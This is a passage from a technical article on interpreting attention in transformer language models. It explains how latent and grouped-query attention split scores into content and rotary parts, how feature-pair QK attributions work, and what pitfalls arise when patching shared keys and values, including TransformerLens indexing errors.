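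The remedy follows from the formula. The bulk of the key has to stay unrotated so that absorption still works. Position then needs an additional key that the model can store after rotating it, with no up-projection left to apply. That key must be small, and sharing it among the heads keeps the cost at 64 numbers per token in DeepSeek-V3, where separate rotary keys for 128 heads would take 8,192. Each head keeps its own rotary query, so heads can still prefer different distances:

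q_i^(R,h) = W_QR^h c_i^Q

k_j^R = W_KR x_j

Here both vectors are written before rotation. The full score is

score_ij^h = [(q_i^h)^T k_j^h + (q_i^(R,h))^T R_(j−i) k_j^R] / √(d_h + d_h^R)

where d_h^R is the width of the rotary key. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) uses the same device in a grouped design.

The rotary part of a latent attention layer is multi-query attention. All 128 heads use the same 64-number rotary key for each token, so one can compare the rotary queries of any two heads directly, as with heads that share a key in grouped-query attention (GQA).

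In terms of the residual stream, with the gains of the normalisation folded into the weights, the score becomes

x_i^T [W_QK^h / ρ_j + W_DQ^T (W_QR^h)^T R_(j−i) W_KR] x_j / (ρ_i^Q √192)

An MLA head therefore has one fixed QK matrix and a family of narrower ones, each of rank at most 64. The size of the latent, ρ_j, divides only the fixed part, so the balance between the two parts varies from token to token and can't be determined from the weights alone.

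Scores from the released model need a further correction because DeepSeek extended V3's context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens using YaRN, a method for adapting RoPE to longer texts. DeepSeek applied YaRN only to the rotary key, with settings that include a scaling factor of 0.1 ln 40 + 1, or about 1.37. The model's code contains the rotation speeds and the scale needed to reconstruct exact scores.

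Wang and Kantarcioglu suspect that the separate rotary key, not the compression, explains why MLA did better than MHA in DeepSeek's tests. They point out that DeepSeek reported no experiment isolating the rotary key's effect, so this remains a guess.

### Content and position can flow through either part

The second term of the score, the rotary one, can depend on what the token is as well as where it is. The model computes the rotary key from x_j, the same vector that feeds the latent, and W_KR can read any 64 directions of the residual stream, including those that mark a name or a verb. Two different tokens at the same distance can therefore receive different rotary scores.

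The slow pairs are well suited to carrying such information. With 64 rotary coordinates and the usual base of 10,000, the slowest pair turns by about 0.00013 radians per token. After 1,000 tokens it has turned by less than 8 degrees, and the cosine of that angle is still 0.99. Over that distance, the pair works almost like an unrotated pair of key coordinates.

Position can likewise pass through the latent. Suppose earlier layers write the vector (cos jθ, sin jθ) into the residual stream at each position j. A head whose content part reads these two coordinates at both ends computes

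cos iθ cos jθ + sin iθ sin jθ = cos((j − i)θ)

which is what RoPE would have given for a pair with speed θ. A model need not store position so neatly for the point to hold. The previous-token head of an induction circuit, for example, writes which token came before, and an induction head in an MLA layer could read this information about order through the latent. Researchers can look for position in trained latents with probes, simple classifiers trained on internal vectors, as *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) does.

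"Content part" and "rotary part" name two pathways. Showing that a head relies on the rotary part does not show that it attends by position. To show that, one has to vary the token and the distance separately, keeping the other fixed each time.

### Measuring each part's share

An analyst can compute both parts of an MLA head's score from recorded queries, latents and rotary keys. Comparing their sizes is misleading, because softmax ignores any amount that is added equally to all the scores for a query. In this invented example, a head attends from one position to three others:

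| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content part | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Rotary part | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Attention | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| Attention from the content part alone | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Attention from the rotary part alone | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The content part supplies 20 of the 23 points at position 1, yet on its own it would favour position 3. The rotary part decides where the head attends. A procedure that takes this into account is:

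1. For each query position, record both parts of the score at all positions the head can attend to, with every scale factor included.
2. Subtract from each part its average over those positions.
3. Compute the covariance of each part with the full score, and divide it by the variance of the full score. The two shares add up to one.
4. Recompute the attention pattern from each part alone, and compare it with the real one.
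5. Swap keys between texts at the same position, to see whether changing the token moves the attention.

In the example, step 3 gives shares of −7% for the content part and 107% for the rotary part. A negative share means that the part works against the final ranking. Step 3 counts all positions equally, but in a long text most of them receive almost no attention, so the calculation is worth repeating for just the few positions that compete for the head's attention. The shares also depend on the texts used, and a head that relies on one part on some texts may rely on a different part on others.

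*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) carries out steps 4 and 5 for a head that helps to match brackets. RoPE rotates 64 of the head's 256 query and key coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The full head attends most strongly to the matching opening bracket in 17.57% of cases. Using only the unrotated coordinates, it does so in 15.27% of cases, and using only the rotated ones, in 0.041%. Replacing the key at the opening bracket with one from another sequence, which had a different type of bracket at the same position, reduced average attention there from 0.183 to 0.063.

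The key swap shows that the head responds to the type of bracket, but not which pathway carried that information, because it replaced the whole key, including the rotated coordinates. The recomputed patterns suggest it was the unrotated pathway. The rotated coordinates are almost useless alone, but they raise the full head's success by 2.3 percentage points, so testing each part of a score separately can miss effects that the parts have together.

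A GQA head with RoPE on all its coordinates has no unrotated part to isolate. One can instead recompute its scores as if all keys were the same distance from the query, which leaves only differences in content. Replacing every key with the average key, while keeping the true distances, leaves only differences in position. The two results may not add up to the real score, because RoPE multiplies content and position together, but they still show whether content or position alone is enough to reproduce the attention pattern.

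### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Knowing that a head attends because of content leaves open which content. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, answer this with what they call QK attributions. They start from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to express a residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature and ideally has a recognisable meaning, such as "first name". The residual vector at position i is then

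x_i = Σ_a z_a(i) f_a + b + e_i

where f_a is the direction of feature a, z_a(i) its strength at position i, b a constant bias and e_i what the dictionary fails to capture. Inserting this on both sides of the QK circuit turns the score into a sum over pairs. A feature a at the query position and a feature c at the key position contribute

z_a(i) z_c(j) f_a^T W_QK f_c / √d_h

and further terms involve the biases and errors. With 50 active features at each position there are 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms. Kamath and colleagues list them by size and read off the largest. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the two factors: f_a^T W_QK f_c follows from the weights and says what the head could respond to, while the strengths say what is present in a given text.

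Kamath and colleagues choose which heads to explain by calculating how much of one feature's effect on another passes through each head. This number is the product of the two features' strengths, the attention weight, and the match between the target feature and the output of the head's OV circuit for the source feature.

The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The heads that carry the name forward attend more strongly to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the key side, the model named generic aunts instead. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", a head's query features for "Mary" matched its key features for "token after Mary", and the aunt features matched each other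 independently, so one pair of directions could not have described the head's behaviour.

In another example, Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match. Yellow-banana feature pairs raise these heads' attention scores, and red-banana pairs lower them. Other heads attend if the two clash, and the pairs have the opposite effects on their scores. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side of both sets of heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18 + 5 = 23" from a false sum, apparently without the model first computing the answer.

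These interventions are stronger evidence for the explanations than the list of terms alone. In the "Aunt Sally" case, though, the researchers had to change about 3 to 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending.

The method explains one score at a time, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. A feature pair that adds five points at every position has no effect on attention, and a head may attend to one token because negative terms lower the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can see these negative terms but have to search for the important ones by hand. In a multiple-choice example, the dictionary's errors hid part of the mechanism that recognises the right answer.

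Franco and colleagues account for the competition between tokens for attention. They split the output of every earlier component along the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix, then remove pieces until the attention weight itself falls below a threshold. On the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, their traces contained 87 components on average, compared with 688 for an earlier method that used a linear stand-in for softmax. The new method also defines the pieces more narrowly, so the change in how it handles softmax explains only some of the reduction. In a statistical test, 31% of the pieces in Gemma 2 2B had a description that fitted better than chance, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small.

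Most of these pieces lie along a single singular direction, but that may not mean attention has a simple structure. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained pairs of single query and key directions to reproduce whole attention patterns, and could not match the patterns closely with a reasonably small number of active pairs. Around a thousand induction-like pairs accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. The findings are compatible, since removing one direction can break a particular match even if many directions shape the full pattern. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features in query-key space without training a dictionary, so sparse autoencoders are not the only way to get them.

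### Feature pairs when heads share keys

Kamath and colleagues state their method for standard attention and expect it to extend to other designs. The extension to shared keys is derived here. In a GQA layer with RoPE, the weight of a feature pair in head h at offset D is

(W_Q^h f_a)^T R_D (W_K^g f_c) / √d_h

The last factor, the projected key feature, is the same for all siblings, so an analyst can compute it once per group and combine it with each sibling's query features. A pair's weight also depends on the distance between the tokens, so weights tabulated at one distance may have the wrong sign at another.

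If W_K^g maps one feature to an unusually long vector, that feature may appear near the top of every sibling's table. Finding the same key features in two siblings' tables is therefore weak evidence that the heads perform similar functions. The query features are more informative because each head projects them with its own map. The siblings also share errors, because anything the dictionary misses at the key position enters all their scores through the same vector W_K^g e_j.

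In MLA, one projects a key feature f_c into the latent once per layer, as W_DKV f_c, and into the rotary key once, as W_KR f_c. Every head can then take dot products of these two projections with its absorbed and rotary queries, respectively. Storing the projections for a dictionary of 16,384 features at DeepSeek-V3's widths takes about 9.4 million numbers, while separate content keys for all 128 heads would take 268 million. One still has to divide the pair's content weight by the recorded ρ_i^Q and ρ_j, and its rotary weight by ρ_i^Q.

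Each feature pair now has a fixed content weight and a rotary weight that varies with distance, so we can test directly what the rotary part carries. If features for names or verbs contribute heavily through the slow rotary pairs, and those contributions differ between tokens at the same distance, then the "position" pathway carries content.

### Feature tables for two Gemma 2 heads

Gemma 2 2B is a small GQA model with eight query heads and four KV heads per layer, and Google DeepMind has published sparse autoencoders for it, called Gemma Scope. Feature tables for heads 0 and 7 of layer 13 illustrate what one can learn from the weights without running the model. With contiguous numbering, where neighbouring query heads share a KV head, these two heads use different KV heads, so they are not siblings.

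Many of the strongest pairs in head 7 match a feature with itself. They often come in sets of four, such as this one:

| Head 7 | Key: conditional phrases or questions | Key: technical terms for performance |
|---|---|---|
| Query: conditional phrases or questions | 0.328 | −0.327 |
| Query: technical terms for performance | −0.324 | 0.322 |

Each feature raises the attention score when paired with itself and lowers it when paired with the other. The four numbers are nearly equal in size, so a single axis can account for them, with the two features at opposite ends. They may therefore reflect one distinction that the head makes, which neither feature's label describes.

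The pairs in head 0 are much weaker, at most about 0.10, compared with 0.33 in head 7. Of the 31 strongest, 14 share a query feature for numbers in lists. The normalisation gains may simply make that feature's vector longer.

Some entries in the tables for what the heads write are plausible, such as head 0's link from scientific research to verb forms for completed actions. Others make no evident sense, such as a strong link in head 7 from the word "already" to scientific measurements. The feature labels could be poor, or each head may mix many functions. The tables also leave out the MLP block between the attention output and the features it is compared with. They come from weights alone, so they cannot show whether two features ever occur in the same text or whether the model's predictions depend on the pair.

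The main limitation of the tables of query-key pairs is that they leave out RoPE, so they only cover offset 0. A separate calculation, which scored the autoencoder's bias vector against itself at different distances, suggests that head 0 attends mostly to the previous token, which a table for offset 0 cannot explain. Recomputing the table with R_(−1) between the query and key maps would show which feature pairs, if any, strengthen or weaken the head's attention to the previous token.

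## Ablating and patching when one component serves several heads

Ablation and patching are harder to interpret when heads share components. Changing one key or value in GQA affects several heads, and changing the latent in MLA affects the whole layer, so an analyst has to decide how much to change at once.

### Places to intervene

The number of sites in one layer depends on the kind of vector:

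| Site | GQA, H = 32, G = 8 | DeepSeek-V3 | Question that a patch there answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 32 | 128 | Does information at the attending position steer this head's attention? |
| Attention pattern | 32 | 128 | Does it matter where this head attends? |
| Head output | 32 | 128 | Does this head matter, for whatever reason? |
| Key | 8 | 128, after the up-projection | Does information at the attended position draw attention to it? |
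| Value | 8 | 128, after the up-projection | Does it matter what the heads copy from that position? |
| KV latent | none | 1 | Does it matter what the layer reads there, apart from the rotary key? |
| Rotary key | none | 1 | Do the rotary scores for that position matter? |

A query or head output belongs to one head at one position, while a key or value is available to every head in its group, at its own position and all later ones. In a 1,000-token text with four heads per group, changing the value at token 10 can alter 4 × 991 = 3,964 head outputs, whereas patching one head's output at one position alters only that output. A larger effect from patching a value than from patching a head output therefore doesn't show that values matter more.

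The choice of replacement also matters. A zeroed value contributes nothing, but a zeroed key gives a score of zero, which may be high relative to the head's other scores. If a head's scores for the two other tokens are −3 and −4, a token with a zeroed key receives 94% of the attention. Attention knockout stops a head from attending to a token by setting the score to minus infinity.

Zeroing a KV head's values at all positions has exactly the same effect as zeroing the outputs of all the query heads that share it. Replacing the values with their average, however, differs from replacing each query head's output with its average. If every value becomes the average value v̄, each query head outputs W_O^h v̄ at every position, because its attention weights sum to one. The head's own average output is usually different, because attention favours some tokens over others.

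In MLA, keys and values are both computed from the latent, so patching it cannot show which of them carries an effect. Separating them requires patching after the up-projection, replacing either the content keys or the values of all heads. In the absorbed form, one can instead use two latents, one for the attention scores and one for the attention-weighted average.

The effects of patching the keys and values separately need not add up to the effect of patching the latent that produces both. Suppose a head gives a token an attention weight of 0.5 and the token's value is 2, while all other values are zero. Patching the latent would raise the weight to 0.9 and the value to 4. The head's output is 1.0 originally, 1.8 with new keys only, 2.0 with new values only, and 3.6 with both. The total increase is 2.6, of which 0.8 comes from the keys alone, 1.0 from the values alone, and the remaining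 0.8 only when both change.

### Two siblings that oppose each other

Suppose siblings 1 and 2 attend to tokens A and B with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The shared values are 2 for A and −1 for B, and both heads add what they read to the logit of the right answer with weight 1. (A logit is the model's score for a possible next token.) Their contributions are:

| | Through token A | Through token B | Total |
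|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Head 2 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Both heads | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Removing head 1 alone lowers the logit by 1.7, and removing head 2 alone raises it by 0.7. Removing the KV head they share lowers it by 1.0, which suggests a moderately useful component and hides the fact that head 2 reduces the logit.

Zeroing A's value lowers the logit by 2.0, with 1.8 of that drop coming through head 1. Zeroing B's value raises the logit by 1.0, with 0.9 of that rise coming through head 2. An analyst who patches only the shared values would learn that A supports the answer and B counts against it, but not that A acts mainly through head 1 and B mainly through head 2.

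Knockout, which here stops both heads from attending to A, gives another result. Softmax moves all their attention to B, so each head writes −1 and the logit falls from 1.0 to −2.0. This drop of 3.0 combines the loss of A's value with the extra weight on B's. Changing A's value while keeping the attention patterns fixed measures only what that value contributes.

### Adding up the siblings' gradients

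Patching requires a separate run of the model for each site. Gradients can estimate the effects of patching with less compute, since a single backward pass gives the gradient at every site. For a shared key or value, that gradient is the sum of the gradients each query head's copy would have if the heads did not share it.

To derive this, let L be the quantity of interest, such as a logit, and let u_i be its gradient with respect to the attention layer's output at position i. The value v_j enters that output once per sibling, multiplied by a_ij^h W_O^h, so

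∂L/∂v_j = Σ_h Σ_i a_ij^h (W_O^h)^T u_i

The key k_j, taken before RoPE rotates it, enters one score per sibling and attending position:

∂L/∂k_j = Σ_h Σ_i (∂L/∂score_ij^h) R_(j−i)^T q_i^h / √d_h

∂L/∂score_ij^h = a_ij^h u_i^T W_O^h (v_j − Σ_l a_il^h v_l)

Each sum over h runs over the siblings in the group. The first-order estimate of a patch's effect is the gradient multiplied by the planned change in the key or value, so the estimate for the shared vector is also the sum of the siblings' estimates. Unlike the gradient's length, this estimate does not depend on the basis.

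In the example, the gradient at A's value is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, so reducing that value from 2 to 0 gives an estimated change in output of −2.0. The estimate is exact because the output is linear in the values when the attention patterns stay fixed.

For keys, the sum can mislead because the heads' effects can cancel. The gradient with respect to the score for A is 0.27 for both heads. If a new key for A raises head 1's score by one and lowers head 2's by one, the estimates are +0.27 and −0.27, which sum to zero. The real changes, +0.18 and −0.18, also cancel, so patching the shared key would not affect the logit, even though both attention patterns would change. Summing the absolute values of the heads' estimates, in addition to the ordinary sum, reveals such cases.

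Softmax makes the gradient estimate inaccurate even for a single head. If a new key changes head 1's score for A by five points, the estimated effect is 1.35 in either direction. Raising the score actually adds only 0.30, because the head already gives A 90% of its attention, while lowering it subtracts 2.53. Averaging the gradient over several points between the old key and the new one reduces this error but requires more runs.

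Later layers can also compensate for a change. Suppose a later head adds 0.8 to the logit only when the evidence for the answer is weak. Its gradient may be zero in the intact model, but it becomes active when the KV head is removed, so the logit drops by 0.2 instead of 1.0. Siblings cannot compensate for one another like this because none of them receives another's output within the layer. Kamath and colleagues suspected such compensation in the "Aunt Sally" example.

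Path patching separates direct from indirect effects by restoring later components to their original activations. In this example, it gives the KV head's direct contribution of 1.0, whereas ordinary ablation gives the net loss of 0.2. The direct effect is the better measure of what the head contributes, and the net loss is the better measure of whether the model can do without it.

### Patching a value for one sibling only

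An analyst can change a shared key or value for just one query head by giving each query head its own copy of the KV head, then patching one copy. The copies start out identical, so copying alone doesn't change the model's output. Zeroing A's value only in head 1's copy lowers the logit by 1.8, and zeroing it only in head 2's copy lowers the logit by 0.2.

The main argument for copying is that it isolates a path. If an earlier head writes a name at token A, patching only head 1's copy of the value can show whether head 1 uses that name, even when head 2 reads the same value. Copying also allows GQA models to be analysed at the same level of detail as MHA models, using methods written for MHA without modification.

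The argument against changing the value for only one head is that no setting of the shared weights could produce the resulting state. Token A has one value vector in this KV head, so head 1 can't receive 0 from it while head 2 receives 2. Even if an engineer found that the value matters mostly through head 1, any edit to the stored value would also reach head 2.

This objection limits what we can conclude from the experiment more than it counts against running it. Ordinary patching also inserts part of one run into another, so it combines activations that may never occur together. Patching one copy of a value has the same effect as adding a_ij^h W_O^h Δv to that head's output at each attending position. Patching one copy of a key has the same effect as changing one head's attention scores for one token. Both are valid tests of what a query head does, but neither shows that the shared vector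 has separate parts for separate heads.

When each head's copy is patched separately, the effects on the layer's output add up exactly to the effect of patching the shared vector. This holds even for keys, because each copy enters only one head's softmax. The effects on the final logits may not add up, since later layers respond nonlinearly. Any difference between their sum and the effect of patching the shared vector measures how much the later layers' response depends on several heads that share the vector changing together.

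MLA raises a similar difficulty. One can patch a single head's key after the up-projection, but usually no latent would produce the resulting combination of keys and values. The other 127 keys and all 128 values are computed from the same 512-number latent, and holding them all fixed normally leaves the latent no freedom to change. A latent can generally give one head a new 128-number key if at most three other keys or values must be preserved, since 4 × 128 = 512 (ignoring the normalisation).

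### Counting the inputs in a circuit graph

Many studies describe a circuit as a graph whose edges run from one component's output to a later component's input. The size of such a graph depends on how the researchers count shared inputs. For a layer with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads:

| Inputs to one layer | Ungrouped | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 32 | 32 |
| Keys | 32 | 8 |
| Values | 32 | 8 |
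| Total | 96 | 48 |

The convention changes the relative sizes of circuits as well as their absolute sizes. One query head with its key and value counts as three inputs either way, which is 3.1% of the ungrouped total and 6.3% of the grouped one. All four query heads in a group, with their keys and values, count as 12 ungrouped inputs or 6 grouped ones. The four-head circuit is four times as large as the one-head circuit in the ungrouped graph, but only twice as large in the grouped graph.

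Circuit sizes can be compared only if the circuits use the same convention. An analyst can easily convert an ungrouped circuit into a grouped one by including a shared input whenever any sibling's copy is in the circuit. The result is only a candidate, because patching the shared input may have effects that cancelled or stayed below a threshold when the copies were patched individually. Converting a grouped circuit into an ungrouped one requires new experiments, because the grouped circuit doesn't show which siblings needed the input.

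An MHA layer with 32 heads has 96 inputs under both conventions, so the choice of convention could make a GQA model's circuits look smaller than an MHA model's even if their heads work the same way. Comparisons across architectures, including the ablation study of Pythia and Qwen2.5 models discussed later, therefore need to state which convention they use. The gap is wider for MLA. Counting a query, key and value for each head gives 384 inputs in a DeepSeek-V3 layer, while counting 128 queries, one latent and one rotary key gives 130.

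### What TransformerLens records

In TransformerLens, W_K and W_V return an expanded list of matrices, one per query head, while _W_K and _W_V hold the stored matrices. TransformerLens creates the expanded list anew each time, so changing one of its entries does not change the model. An analyst who tries to ablate a head this way may wrongly conclude that the head has no effect.

The activations have a similar trap. A hook is a point in the computation where an analyst can record or replace an activation. In the older HookedTransformer interface, the hooks for a layer with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads have these sizes:

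| Hook | Default | With ungroup_grouped_query_attention |
|---|---|---|
| hook_q | 32 heads | 32 heads |
| hook_k | 8 heads | 32 heads |
| hook_v | 8 heads | 32 heads |

By default, the model expands keys and values after these hooks, so a patch reaches all the heads that share them. With the option on, the model expands them before the hooks, so a patch reaches only one head. The option separates only the activations, and the heads still share the stored weights. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists the option as added in version 2.6.0, so code for earlier versions has to copy the keys and values itself.

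The most dangerous mistake is to use a query head's number as a KV head index. For example, query head 5 in this layer uses KV head 1. If an analyst passes 5 to hook_k under the default setting, the program patches KV head 5, which serves query heads 20 to 23. It gives no warning because index 5 exists. Indices 8 to 31 are out of range and stop the program, so the error is silent only for query heads below 8.

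The library's patching functions can lead to this error. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025), the functions that sweep over heads use the number of query heads as their range, even for keys and values. On a grouped model with eight KV heads, a full sweep would therefore patch KV heads 0 to 7 and then fail at index 8. An analyst who supplies a shorter list of heads may get a complete table with the wrong labels. Switching on the ungroup option makes the sweep run, but each key or value entry then describes a patch for only one of the query heads that share a KV head.

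With ungrouping on, index 1 refers to query head 1's copy of KV head 0, so treating it as KV head 1 would be the opposite mistake.

Such errors also occur in widely used software. *Fix num_heads in _upad_input* describes a bug in transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models. A variable named num_heads held the number of KV heads, and the code used it to reshape the queries, which have a different number of heads.

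One can catch most indexing mistakes by adding a small amount to a single KV head's value and recording which head outputs change in the same layer. Exactly m outputs should change, one for each query head that shares the KV head, and with contiguous numbering these heads should be adjacent. The same test works for keys if one records attention scores instead. Replacing an activation with itself is a useful second check because it should have no effect.

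The library can also give each head's query, key and value a separate input, which allows patching along single edges of a circuit graph. With grouped attention, the key and value inputs have one entry per KV head, which matches the grouped count of 48. Another setting, use_attn_in, gives each attention head one separate input for its query, key and value together. TransformerLens' *Releases* notes that a later version raises an error when someone combines this setting with grouped attention. A single list of inputs cannot have both 32 entries for queries and 8 for keys.

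Version 3 replaces HookedTransformer with TransformerBridge, which wraps the original Hugging Face model and, according to TransformerLens, supports more than 50 architectures. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives the size of the key and value hooks as n_heads and does not mention grouping, so anyone using these hooks on a GQA model should print the shapes of the recorded tensors before interpreting an index.

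The new interface keeps the original weights by default, whereas the older one folded the normalisation into them, so measures based on weights can differ between versions. TransformerLens also makes the model compute attention in a way that exposes scores and patterns, which shifts results by about 0.001 in 32-bit arithmetic compared with Hugging Face's default method. An analyst who measures small patching effects should run both the original and the patched model with the same attention method.

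### Tools for latent attention

TransformerLens now has a component for MLA, which its adapter for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 uses. As TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mla_attention module* describes, the component computes attention step by step in the expanded form and has hooks at both the shared and the separate vectors:

| Hook | What it holds | What a patch there can change |
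|---|---|---|
| hook_kv_latent | KV latent | Content keys and values of all heads |
| hook_rot_k | Rotary key, after rotation | Rotary scores of all heads |
| hook_k | Complete keys, after the up-projection and RoPE | Scores of one head or several |
| hook_v | Values, after the up-projection | What one head or several copy |
| hook_q_latent | Query latent | Queries of all heads |
| hook_z | Head outputs, before the output map | Contribution of one head or several |

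These hooks are enough to separate the latent's effects. Patching hook_kv_latent gives the joint effect, and patching the keys and values separately gives the effect through each. Each complete key includes the rotary part, so testing the content keys alone requires leaving that part unchanged. The keys in hook_k are already rotated, so moving one to a different position would also carry over the rotation from its old position.

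The usual W_Q, W_K and W_V are not available for these models, so an analyst must assemble the circuits from the down-projections and up-projections. The component also does not support separate inputs for each head's query, key and value, so patching a single edge of a circuit graph requires custom code.

Software built for fast text generation may compute separate keys for each head only while it processes the prompt. vLLM, a program for serving language models, switches between the expanded and absorbed forms depending on how its scheduler labels the work, according to its *mla attention* documentation. An intervention written for the prompt may therefore have no matching vectors to act on once the answer begins.

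### How two studies chose their unit

Dang and colleagues used both query heads and KV heads to study plural pronouns. They wrote 300 prompts with pairs such as "Mary and her sister" and 300 with pairs such as "Mary and her bike", for which a plural pronoun is less natural. They kept only the "sister"-type prompts for which the model predicted a plural pronoun. They then inserted activations from the "bike"-type prompts and measured the percentage change in the probability of "them". In another version, they replaced "and" with "with".

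In Qwen3-1.7B, only the attention block of layer 23 affected the prediction directly. Dang and colleagues singled out heads 12 and 13 in that layer, then patched queries at the last token and keys and values at the second entity, "her sister". Patching the queries had no effect, while patching the keys and values strongly reduced the probability of the plural pronoun.

The two heads share keys and values, so changing a shared key or value affects both. The reduction is therefore their joint effect, and it does not establish that each head depends on the second entity's value. The earlier patches of separate head outputs show that both heads matter, but not which inputs each depends on. Patching the value for one head at a time would test whether each depends on it.

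Dang and colleagues then traced the second entity's value back to KV heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21. Among the query heads that use those KV heads, they found that head 9 of layer 17 had the strongest effect. If query heads are numbered contiguously within each group, head 9 shares KV head 4 with head 8, so measuring the effect at the KV head alone could not have distinguished the two. The researchers could distinguish them because they also had results for individual query heads.

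Another problem is that Dang and colleagues explain this link by describing how head 9 attends from the last token to the phrase "Mary and her sister". A head's output at the last token cannot affect an earlier token's value, because information in these models only flows forwards. Explaining how head 9 contributes to the second entity's value requires its attention pattern from that entity's own position.

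Similar attention patterns appear in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium. GPT2-medium has 16 query heads and 16 KV heads per layer, so patching a value there affects one head, rather than every head that shares the value as in Qwen3-0.6B. The agreement suggests the general mechanism does not depend on sharing, but effect sizes for keys and values measure different things in the two families.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* uses the KV head as its unit of analysis. LLaVA-OneVision-7B has 28 layers with 4 KV heads each, so each part of an image has 112 values in the language model. The study tested whether these values contain enough information for tasks such as outlining objects. On matching points between two images, the best KV head scored 46.1, compared with 36.9 for the language model's visual input.

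The KV head is the natural unit for this test because its sibling query heads share the same vectors, so testing each one would give the same result seven times. But a value can contain information that the model doesn't use. In 33.3% of questions about artistic style, comparing the image values gave the right answer while the model gave a wrong one. The siblings may not attend to the relevant parts of the image, their output maps may suppress the information, or later layers may not use it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires intervening on query heads and later components.

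The researchers also intervened on KV heads whose image keys hardly vary between pictures. Using 1,000 photographs, they found 42 such KV heads, with 20 in the first 8 layers, 8 in the next 10 and 14 in the last 10. They prevented text tokens from attending to these KV heads' image keys but left the text keys alone. The table gives the resulting F1 scores on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture. The researchers ran the same kind of intervention on the Qwen model.

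| Image keys blocked | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 87.9 |
| Early layers | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| Middle layers | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Late layers | 81.2 | 89.2 |

Blocking the early keys seriously hurt performance, while blocking the late ones improved it. The researchers conclude that the late image values probably contain artefacts instead of useful visual information. Knockout alone cannot establish this, because it also shifts attention to the text, as the loss of 3.0 in the example of two siblings illustrates. Replacing the values while keeping the attention patterns fixed would test the explanation more directly.

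Intervening on KV heads also limits the conclusion. Each KV head serves seven query heads, so the late intervention changed 98 attention patterns. Some of these query heads may have harmed the answers while others helped, and blocking only the harmful ones might have improved the scores further.

### Query heads, groups or neither

The case for treating the query head as the unit of intervention is that each one has its own attention pattern and output map. Query heads that share keys and values can attend to different tokens and push the prediction in opposite directions, and only interventions on individual query heads reveal this. Most earlier findings about attention also concern complete multi-head attention (MHA) heads, and the closest equivalent is a query head with its copy of the shared key and value maps.

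McCormick (2025) suggests the opposite reading, in which the whole group is one head. He asks whether one attention head could use several combinations of the same messages from earlier tokens, and identifies GQA as a design that does this. This reading resembles the formula that treats a group as one head with a variable output matrix.

The example of the two opposing siblings supports McCormick's reading in one respect. Both heads write with the same output weight, so exchanging their patterns leaves the logit at 1.0. A single head that attends equally to A and B and writes with weight 2 would also contribute 1.0. The apparent opposition is therefore a difference in how the two heads divide a sum, which doesn't affect the group's output. If their output maps differ, the division matters, because exchanging the patterns generally changes the result.

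Treating each group as a single unit becomes less informative as groups get larger. A group has two query heads in Qwen3-1.7B and seven in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, while in MQA it contains every query head in the layer. But treating each query head as a separate unit can make effects that come from the group's shared value look like independent evidence for several mechanisms.

In their article for the Transformer Circuits Thread, Kamath and colleagues give a reason to choose neither the query head nor the group as the unit. They treat heads as carriers of interactions between features, so a mechanism spread across several heads appears as one interaction. Their "Aunt Sally" example involved too many heads for one query head or one group to capture the whole mechanism.

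An analyst who works with features still has to choose where to intervene. Suppressing a feature in the residual stream before the layer can change every query, key and value computed from it. Suppressing it only in the input to a KV head changes the keys or values for all the query heads that share it, while suppressing it in the copy for one query head tests only that head's use of the feature. An explanation in terms of features therefore has to state which of these interventions supports it.

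## Measuring whether one head feeds another

Path patching can show that a later head depends on an earlier one, but GPT-2 small alone has 9,504 such pairs to test. A composition score, which needs only the weights, helps an analyst decide which pairs to test first.

### Three links and one score

Call the earlier head the writer, w, and the later one the reader, r. The writer's output can enter the reader's keys (K-composition), queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition). Elhage and colleagues measure each link by the norm of a product of matrices, divided by the product of their norms:

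C_K = ‖W_QK^r W_OV^w‖ / (‖W_QK^r‖ ‖W_OV^w‖)

C_Q = ‖(W_QK^r)^T W_OV^w‖ / (‖W_QK^r‖ ‖W_OV^w‖)

C_V = ‖W_OV^r W_OV^w‖ / (‖W_OV^r‖ ‖W_OV^w‖)

All norms are Frobenius norms. The writer's output can also enter the keys and the queries at once. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that a score for this case could never exceed C_K or C_Q, so three scores are enough.

The order of the factors matters because moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other preserves the eigenvalues but not the norm. Elhage and colleagues published a diagram computed with the factors in the wrong order, and the corrected version showed more composition.

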